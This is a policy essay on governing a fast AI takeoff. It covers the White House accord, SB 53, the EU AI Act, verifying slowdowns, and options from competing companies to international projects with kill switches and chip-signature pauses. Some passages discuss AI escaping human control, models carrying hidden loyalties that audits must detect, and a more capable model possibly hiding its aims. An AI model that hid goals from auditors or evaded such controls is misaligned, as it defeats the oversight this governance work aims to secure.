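On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press describes the accord as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and no court can enforce it. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may progress or how much of its research it may hand to AI. An auditor could still be useful if a company later agreed to such a limit, because the auditor would already be in place to check compliance.

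California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. A company that automates its research must therefore consider what might go wrong, but the law doesn't limit how fast it can proceed.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of these risks, and the ability to automate AI research as a capability that can contribute to them. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so it might not cover a model that a developer kept for its own research. That would be a large gap in a hard takeoff, because the most important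 models could be ones that developers never release.

The United States might replace state AI rules with federal ones. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company from developing or deploying a system. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi considered the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin also complained that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with regulations contains no binding rules on internal use.

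### Slowing down alone

A developer that slows down alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and halves its pace. Its rival catches up after four months, when the leader has made two months less progress than it otherwise would have. The rival then moves ahead, and slowing the former leader further adds no delay. If the leading American companies are zero to two months apart, none of them can delay the frontier much by itself.

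Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. After the White House accord, the company said that "you can't do safety from second place". The reasoning is sound if rivals are close behind and careless, but careless developers can make the same argument.

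The calculation also assumes that rivals ignore what the leader does. Some of them learn from its published research and models, so a slower leader might slow them too. A company that stopped at its own threshold would also give governments a much clearer warning than an essay would. These effects could make a lone pause worth more than two months, but nobody knows how much more.

A conditional promise avoids part of the problem. Anthropic says it will follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Some early proposals for safety commitments included "escape clauses", which release a company if a rival that hasn't made the same promise is close to overtaking it. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *responsible scaling policy v3*, accepts that such clauses are reasonable but says they had never heard Anthropic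 employees describe the company's commitments as conditional.

If each company promises to slow down only as long as the others do, one company that suspects cheating can speed up again and release the rest from their promises. A conditional slowdown therefore lasts only as long as each company can see what the others are doing.

### Checking a slowdown

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors can count the chips inside. A new training method is easier to hide, since it might be only a few pages of code. A company could therefore appear to keep to an agreed limit while its AI systems found ways to double the efficiency of its software. It could save those discoveries until the agreement ended, then use them to make a sudden jump in AI ability.

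METR's wide range for Anthropic shows how hard such gains are to measure directly, even with the company's cooperation. An inspector enforcing a limit of twice the old pace couldn't have told whether Anthropic was complying. The study also took 11 weeks, about a third of an eight-month takeoff. Evaluators already working inside the company could respond faster, but they would be just as uncertain about what the test scores mean.

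Restrictions on activities are easier to check than restrictions on progress. An inspector can find out whether a company has started a large training run, or whether a named person approved it, without knowing how much better the resulting model is. Companies could also agree on how to divide their compute. Anthropic has reported that safety work received 6% of its compute for AI research during a sample week in July, so it can already measure the split. By the same 0.6 rule, if Anthropic had to move nine tenths of its research compute to serving customers, its software progress would fall to about a quarter of its former pace.

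A chip running Claude for a customer, though, looks the same from outside as a chip running Claude as a researcher. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors would need the company's logs and good reason to believe that neither the staff nor the AI had altered them. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, which could serve this purpose if outsiders could examine them.

Thorough inspection may also spread the knowledge it is meant to contain. To judge how fast a company is moving, evaluators have to learn which methods are working. Anthropic removed this kind of detail from METR's report. Companies in the same country could probably agree on evaluators who would keep such details secret. Rival governments would find that much harder, because each would suspect the other's inspectors of trying to copy its research.

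## Who should control the transition

Rival companies or countries would have less need to inspect one another if they worked on a single project. The project would also have fewer competitors, so it could stop for a few months without falling behind. But its leaders would have more power than the head of any company has now, and fewer outsiders would understand the technology well enough to catch them misusing it.

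The four main options are a few competing companies under ordinary law, one national project, one international project, and wide distribution of advanced AI. They differ in whether anyone could slow the work at the decisive moment, whether someone inside could seize control, how hard the model would be to steal, and whether rivals would accept the arrangement.

### Competing companies under ordinary law

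*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which AI companies sell shares to investors everywhere, including foreign governments, while their home government sets safety rules and promises not to seize the companies. The model improves on an arrangement the world is already close to. A rival state that owned part of a company would lose money by sabotaging it. Bostrom also thinks that established property law may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented in a hurry. He isn't highly confident in the model, and published it so that people could compare it with the alternatives.

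Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was a step towards this model, but owning shares doesn't always bring control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of all shares, in the 1,000-vote class, and the public held the rest, in the one-vote class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread the votes widely. Even then, most people would have very little say, because the richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth.

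Competing companies find it hard to slow down together, and Bostrom concedes that new regulation would come too late in a fast takeoff. The outcome would then depend heavily on the values and competence of a few people in key positions. He suggests placing officials inside the companies or holding regular meetings with a government task force that might include the President and leaders of Congress.

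The main check on an ambitious chief executive is the government of the country where the company is based. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more force and can intervene. But intervening could turn the company into a national project, set up in haste and without the involvement of other countries.

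### One national project

In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a national Manhattan-style programme. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined what would change if Western AGI development became a single project.

The merged project might gain a larger lead, which it could later use to pause. By the 0.6 rule used earlier, three equal companies that pooled their compute would progress about 1.9 times as fast as one. After six months, they would be more than five months ahead of a foreign rival that started level with them and progressed at the pace of a single company. But if the rival merged three companies of its own, neither side would gain a lead and both would reach AGI sooner. A government that merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause.

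A merger could raise or lower the risk of theft. If each of three companies has an independent 20% chance of having its model stolen, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. A single project with the same security would face a 20% chance, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks. The government could also help several companies protect their models without merging them.

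The greatest danger of a merged project is that someone inside it would seize control. A merger removes both the competitors most able to expose a hidden loyalty and the commercial pressure to sell the best model instead of keeping it. It also brings the project closer to the President, who would otherwise be an outside check on it. For this reason, Forethought concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, but is very uncertain about this. It thinks a project's design matters more than whether there is one project or several.

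People's views on merging also depend on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. Suppose merging would remove a quarter of that risk. If the risk is 8%, merging removes 2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 points to the risk of an equally bad dictatorship. If the risk is 40%, merging removes 10 points, which could justify a much larger increase in the risk of dictatorship. The Forethought researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which helps explain their conclusion.

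They also describe a national project with much narrower powers. It would run only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. Several private companies would then adapt models close to its best and sell access to them. The law could also bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. However, competition forces companies to share their products, while a national project would share its models only because a policy required it to, and it might ignore that policy once it was powerful enough. The researchers hadn't seen a plan that seemed strong enough to prevent this.

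### One international project

The United States has shared a strategic technology before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, an organisation that owned a global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite system alone, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries.

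At first, the United States had 60.1% of Intelsat's votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, which it couldn't get without some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only another 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. European countries could therefore delay those decisions but not block them forever.

Intelsat took only two years to set up, partly because few countries were involved and they left the permanent terms for later. Those terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

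Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. Others, including China, could join later. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project, and the project would pay one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

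The United States would hold 52% of the shares, enough to settle most questions alone. The other founders would hold 15% between them. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what limits to place on its values, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

The need for six founders may be the more important protection. Companies could buy some of the remaining shares but couldn't vote with them. If companies bought all the 23% on offer and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes (67.5%), enough for a two-thirds majority without any other country.

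The proposal also includes physical limits on American control. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and decrypting it would require the consent of two thirds of them. This would protect a stored model better than a running one, because a model has to be decrypted to run, and half of the chips would be in the United States.

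Forethought also wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, but it would also give the project a lead that it could use to stop and start development. That makes sense only if the members stop when they need to. They might disagree about whether to stop, and including more countries would add bureaucracy and give spies more people to target.

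Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models could get cheap access to its AI, a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China might still build its own system, just as the Soviet Union built its own communications satellite network, Intersputnik. Intersputnik remained small, but China is a much stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in satellites.

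A coalition includes more governments that can object to a power grab, but leaves fewer powerful countries outside it to resist one. *AGI and World Government* points out that a coalition could include the whole chip supply chain, leaving outsiders without their best means of pressure. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview with the Forethought philosopher, says the institute's work presents a multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one, not necessarily as the ideal.

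A "CERN for AI" would be a laboratory run jointly by many governments, like CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The International Center for Future Generations published a European proposal for one in 2024. Bostrom thinks that such a laboratory might treat countries more equally than a national project would, but that its international staff would make secrets hard to protect. Companies and states would also continue their own projects unless a binding agreement stopped them.

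### Spreading advanced AI widely

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposes building technology that helps defenders more than attackers and doesn't put a central authority in charge. He imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. The outbreak ends after two months because enough people wear masks or stay home when their devices warn them.

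Buterin thinks defences need to spread along with powerful AI. If everyone has powerful AI and attacking is easier than defending, people may fight until the strongest wins, or a self-appointed protector may take permanent control. He also distrusts central control because those in control are often the source of the danger. For example, governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he considers militaries the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

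The objection he found most compelling was that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, leaving too little time to build all these defences. In response, he first proposes making people legally liable for the harm AI causes. Liability could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, giving them a reason to secure it.

If that isn't enough, Buterin would build a way to pause AI into the hardware. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each set of signatures would authorize every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't shut down one owner and spare another. He wants to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years.

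By the 0.6 rule, slowing a project from ten times the old pace to the old pace takes a cut of about 98%, so 90% would be too small but 99% would be enough.

### Why pausing and spreading power conflict

| Arrangement | Can it slow down? | Could an insider seize it? | Can it prevent theft? | Would rivals accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Only with a law or an agreement | An executive might try, but competitors and the government could resist | Thieves have several targets | They could buy shares but would probably keep their own projects |
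| National project | Yes, if it is far ahead of other countries | Most easily, because the government is already involved | Security could be strong, but so would the attacks | They would probably speed up their own projects |
| International project | Yes, if members agree and outsiders are far behind | Less easily, because several governments must consent | Security could be strong, but more countries have access | Allies might join, but China might not |
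| Wide distribution | Only with something like a shared off switch | Nobody has much more than anyone else to seize | Thieves wouldn't need to steal an open model | They would get the technology, but so would dangerous users |

Having more AI projects makes a pause harder to agree on, but it also makes a power grab easier to stop. If each project independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to a pause, the chance that all of them agree is 51% with three projects and 11% with ten. But if each rival independently has a 50% chance of exposing a power grab, the chance of exposure is 75% with two rivals and zero with none.

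This conflict is less severe if the people who can stop AI are different from the people who can use it. Buterin's weekly signatures would separate these two groups. Bostrom suggests something similar for American data centres, which could run only while enough foreign countries kept sending signed messages. In both designs, the keyholders could shut the system down but couldn't use it to rule anyone.

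The number of signatures needed matters. Suppose three bodies decide independently, and each has a 70% chance of recognising a real emergency and a 5% chance each year of ordering a needless shutdown.

| Who must agree to stop the chips | Chance of stopping in a real emergency | Chance of a needless stop each year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 97% | 14% |
| Any two | 78% | 0.7% |
| All three | 34% | 0.01% |

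Buterin's version requires signatures from all three bodies to keep the chips running, so any one body could stop them. That is the safest rule in an emergency, but it would let each body threaten a shutdown to get what it wanted. Requiring two bodies to agree to a shutdown would prevent this, but the chips would then keep running through more emergencies. Both systems are only proposals.

### A takeoff of three months or ten years

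A three-month takeoff would leave no time to set up a new institution. Intelsat took two years, and Buterin's system would work only if developers had already installed the special chips. The arrangement in place at the start would probably last to the end, unless a government seized the leading company.

For a three-month takeoff, an international project with working vetoes looks best, but only if it already exists. If companies are still competing, it is safer for governments to order them all to stop, leaving the models where they are, than to rush a national merger. A rushed merger would put the best AI under one government before anyone had tested the checks on it.

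Temporary arrangements could also become permanent. Forethought wants members to renegotiate the project's terms no more than five years after AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. After a three-month takeoff, superintelligence could exist for four years and nine months before the five-year deadline, and whoever controlled it might no longer need the other members. A ten-year takeoff would be only half complete after five years, so those members would still have bargaining power.

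A ten-year takeoff strengthens the case for several companies and wider access. Governments would have time to pass laws and install defences, and rivals would have time to catch up. Progress would probably also depend more on new chips and factories, which Davidson and colleagues expect to spread power among more countries. A single project would have ten years to entrench itself. Companies could coordinate shorter pauses when they were most needed, for example if governments required a central body to approve any training run that would produce a much more capable model.

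Nobody can be sure beforehand how long the takeoff will last. Keeping AI development spread across several companies, while building a shared way to stop them, would be useful whether the takeoff is short or long. Governments could also draft an international agreement in advance, as Forethought recommends, in case a crisis suddenly makes one politically possible.

### Checks on whoever is in control

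Developers can train AI to refuse to help with a power grab. This check partly exists already, since Anthropic's published constitution for Claude includes an instruction to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But the model might not follow written instructions under pressure, and a developer could train a separate internal version without them. In Forethought's proposal, decisions about limits on the AI's values would count as major, so the United States couldn't remove those limits alone.

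Audits could check whether a model has a hidden loyalty. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model and hadn't seen its training data, failed. The result suggests that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, although the objective was much less dangerous than a plan for a coup, and a more capable model might hide its aims better. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept outside evaluators inside their companies, but routine audits for loyalty to a particular leader are still only an idea.

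Congress, the courts and the executive could each have access to advanced AI. Judges and legislators could then use it to examine the President's plans instead of relying on his staff's analysis. This, too, is mostly a proposal, since neither the White House accord nor California's AI law gives Congress or the courts a right to use the best models.

Another proposal would limit how far the leader could pull ahead. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals any model trained with at least ten times less effective compute than its best one. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, buyers would be about a year behind. If progress were ten times as fast, they would be about five weeks behind, whereas a fixed one-year delay would leave them much further behind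 in ability. But the rule would also spread dangerous abilities and give the leader less room to pause.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

By late 2026, some forecasters thought that Anthropic or another developer might meet that condition, but OpenAI was still competing. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and OpenAI can decide for itself whether a rival is careful enough. Keeping the promise would remove a competitor and make a pause easier, but would also give the leader more power. OpenAI could reduce that danger by offering help only if the leader agreed to seek outside approval for major decisions.
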